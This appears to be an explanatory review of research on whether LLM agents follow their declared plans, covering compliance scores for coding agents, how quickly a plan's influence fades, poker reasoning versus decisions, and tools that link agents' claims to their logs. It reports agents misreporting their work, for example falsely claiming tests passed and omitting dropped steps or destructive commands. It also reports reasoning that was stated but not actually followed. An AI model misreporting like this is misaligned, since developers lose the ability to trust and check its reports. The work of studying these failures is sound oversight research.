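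The researchers compared eight settings. One used the standard plan and one used no plan. The other six each made one change, which was to leave out reproduction, leave out validation, add runs of the project's existing tests, add a summary at the end, move the patch before reproduction, or repeat the standard plan every five steps. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

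Their compliance score combines three fractions:

compliance = (coverage · order · fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, order is the share that occur in the right sequence, and fidelity falls if the agent adds phases that weren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its combined score of 0.63 is fairly generous, since it tested nothing.

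With the standard plan, Devstral-small followed the phases in order in nearly every run, though it added steps. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easier bugs, and the DeepSeek models often skipped or reordered phases. Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models.

Compliance alone doesn't show that the plan guided the agent. Devstral-small followed much the same sequence with no plan, presumably from habits learned in training. Even when the instructions said to patch the bug before reproducing it, the model reproduced it first. The DeepSeek models complied less, yet their performance fell more than the others' when the researchers removed the plan. As with the driving models, how closely the actions match the stated plan is a poor guide to how much the plan matters.

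All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but an incomplete plan could be worse than none. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it relied on testing to find and correct bad patches. An incomplete plan can discourage steps, such as testing, that an agent might take by habit if it had no plan. Both GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase.

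The harm varied. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse when the plan left out validation, which it tended to skip anyway. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because without the reproduction phase it wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 main problems, and many runs ended early. Adding a sensible phase could also lower performance. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when it had to run the existing tests first, probably because their long output distracted it from the bug.

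Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models, although compliance clearly rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may have helped the other three stay on task in ways that a compliance score based on four broad phases can't detect.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent might follow its own plan more closely than someone else's. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry out the task one step at a time. The plan remained available to the models, but nothing enforced it. A program counted a plan as followed only if the agent completed every checkable step in order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

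| Tasks | Plans kept, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

In the household game, agents kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. This is partly because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. That may also explain why these figures for whole plans look so much worse than the 28% of steps that agents abandoned in real sessions. The bug-fixing plans averaged about five steps, and an agent that completes each step with an independent probability of 0.72 would complete all five only 19% of the time.

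The figures are also noisy. On a sample of 100 household runs, the program agreed with two human annotators at kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, so it is often unclear even to people whether an agent has kept to its plan.

Oota and colleagues then let the software enforce the plan. In a *fixed* plan, the agent carries out each step without replanning. In a *revisable* one, it can change the remaining steps after each result. In a *hierarchical* one, a coordinator divides the task into smaller goals and hands them to separate workers. These are the shares of software bugs each model fixed:

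| Model | No plan | Plan not enforced | Fixed | Revisable | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38% | 36% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 18% | 22% | 30% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 13% | 13% | 25% | 17% | 29% |

Simply holding an agent to a fixed plan helped the two weaker models considerably but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4. Hierarchical plans worked best for all three models, and some of that gain must come from how these plans divide the work.

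Trying several plans and keeping the most promising result raised DeepSeek-V4 from 48% to 92% in the household game, one of the largest gains in the study. Extra attempts account for part of that gain, but hierarchical plans still reached 84%.

A language model graded how good the household plans looked, and its grades had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.18).

### How quickly a plan's influence fades

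An agent might depart from its plan because the plan has less effect on the network as the task goes on. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this inside Llama-3.1-70B as it played the household game. Just before its second action, they asked the model for a plan. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and observations, but cut out the request and the plan. They compared the network's internal activity with the plan, *h*<sub>A</sub>, and without it, *h*<sub>B</sub>:

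contrast = 1 − cos(*h*<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>B</sub>)

The contrast is 0 if the two sets of activity point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers and 80 tasks, it was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the next action. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop.

This looks like rapid forgetting, but the experiment can't establish that, because cutting out the plan also shortens the history and shifts the position of everything after it. Removing any text of that length might produce a contrast. Mehta and Datta list the controls they would need: irrelevant text of the same length, a shuffled plan, a paraphrase, and versions of the plan with parts removed.

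The plan's influence could also seem to fade faster than it does. After the first action, both histories contain thoughts the agent wrote while it could see the plan. These thoughts may repeat parts of the plan, which can then keep guiding the agent even in the history that no longer contains the plan itself. In a small test of another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over the task instead of shrinking.

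The researchers also tested what happens when software deletes old messages to save space. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When it kept only its basic instructions and the last four messages, the success rate fell to 22.0%, and keeping the plan as well did not help (20.7%). The agent evidently needed to know what it had already seen and done. In another test, repeating the plan during the task made no difference, unlike the reminders in SWE-agent. The household tasks were short, and a plan for how to fix a bug may be more useful to repeat than a list of objects to pick up.

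### Between the reasoning and the action

An agent's action can match its stated decision even when that decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates the step from reasoning to decision from the step from decision to action, using poker, where the reasoning can be reduced to a numerical rule.

The agent estimated its chance of winning and the *pot odds*, which are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot would then contain. It wrote down both numbers, a rule and a decision, and then acted. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

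In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. By the rule it had just written, it should have raised. It decided to call instead, saying the hand was only marginal.

| Model | Decision breaks the agent's own rule | Action differs from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | not tested | 1.8% |

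The agents nearly always did what they had just said they would do. The larger gap was between their reasoning and their decisions. Of Haiku's departures from the rule, 99.5% were in the cautious direction, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. In a separate comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its departures from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

The rule is crude, and a good player would sometimes call where it requires a raise, so Haiku's caution may have been reasonable in some hands. But even in those hands, Haiku did not base its decision on the rule it wrote down, so its stated reasoning was still misleading.

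Wang also shows that a faulty measurement can easily make agents look unfaithful. A program that inferred the agent's decision from phrases in its free text found a mismatch with the action in 26% of Haiku's cases. The agent often mentioned several options before settling on one, and the program picked the wrong one. Asking the agent to write its decision on a labelled line removed nearly all of the apparent mismatches.

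The low rates in the last column don't apply to long tasks. The poker agent acted immediately after stating its decision, so it had to do little more than repeat a word. A coding agent may write "run the tests" forty steps before it has anything to test, and it learns a lot about the program in between.

### When leaving the plan makes sense

A coding agent should sometimes change its plan because of what it learns while working. Liu and colleagues found between 11 and 34 bugs per model that agents fixed only when they had no plan. Most of these were due to chance, but between 4 and 16 per model held up in repeated runs. In these cases, the standard plan had told the agent to reproduce the bug first. The agent wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. An agent that recognised its test was wrong could have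 departed from the plan and fixed the bug too. The researchers caution that a model might also manage without a test because it had seen the solution in training.

In the real sessions, divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, where 1 means no relationship; 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that departing from the plan carried no penalty. That is reasonable as an average, but the interval is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction, and developers don't notice every fault. Harmful and helpful departures could also cancel out.

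Letting a model replan doesn't guarantee better decisions either. On the software bugs, DeepSeek-V4 did slightly better when it could revise its plan after every step than when the plan was fixed, but Qwen and Gemma did worse.

A score for adherence, or how well an agent follows its plan, should allow for good reasons to change the plan. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) grade the quality of a plan separately from adherence, since an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly. If the agent replans, they compare its actions with the new plan and check whether that plan addresses the reason for the change. This method requires a written plan, so they could not grade adherence for one coding agent that didn't write one.

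The agent that planned to read, write and run might have had a good reason for not running the program, such as a required database that it couldn't reach. By this standard, it should have explained that when it dropped the step, and left "run" out of its report.

### Linking each claim to the log

A developer could check a report much faster if each claim came with a link to the action behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe several tools that do something like this. LEDGER builds a graph that connects an agent's claims to evidence in its session. TRACER attaches the supporting tool result to each claim as the agent writes it, and HANSEL picks out evidence from a web-browsing agent's history.

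Claims about actions are the easiest to link to the log. "I edited the settings file" should link to a logged edit of that file, and "I did not touch the settings file" is supported if the log has no such edit. But about a third of the claims in the real sessions were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug or passing tests. For these, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking to the action that verified the outcome, and marking the claim if there isn't one.

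To verify the claim "all tests pass", the software would need to find a command that ran the tests, check that it reported no failures, and check that the agent changed no code afterwards. Matching words isn't enough, because the agent that falsely reported passing tests had run many commands that named test files, but all of them were searches. Using a language model for the difficult cases brings back the problem of the lenient checker, unless people test that model first.

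Links also can't show what the agent left out of its report. Most omissions are harmless, because few developers need to know about every file the agent opened. But 1,148 of the logged actions, about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The software could list all of these actions next to the report, whether or not the agent mentioned them, and show which planned steps have no matching action.

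It is less certain that such a display would help developers catch more mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found agents' raw logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.
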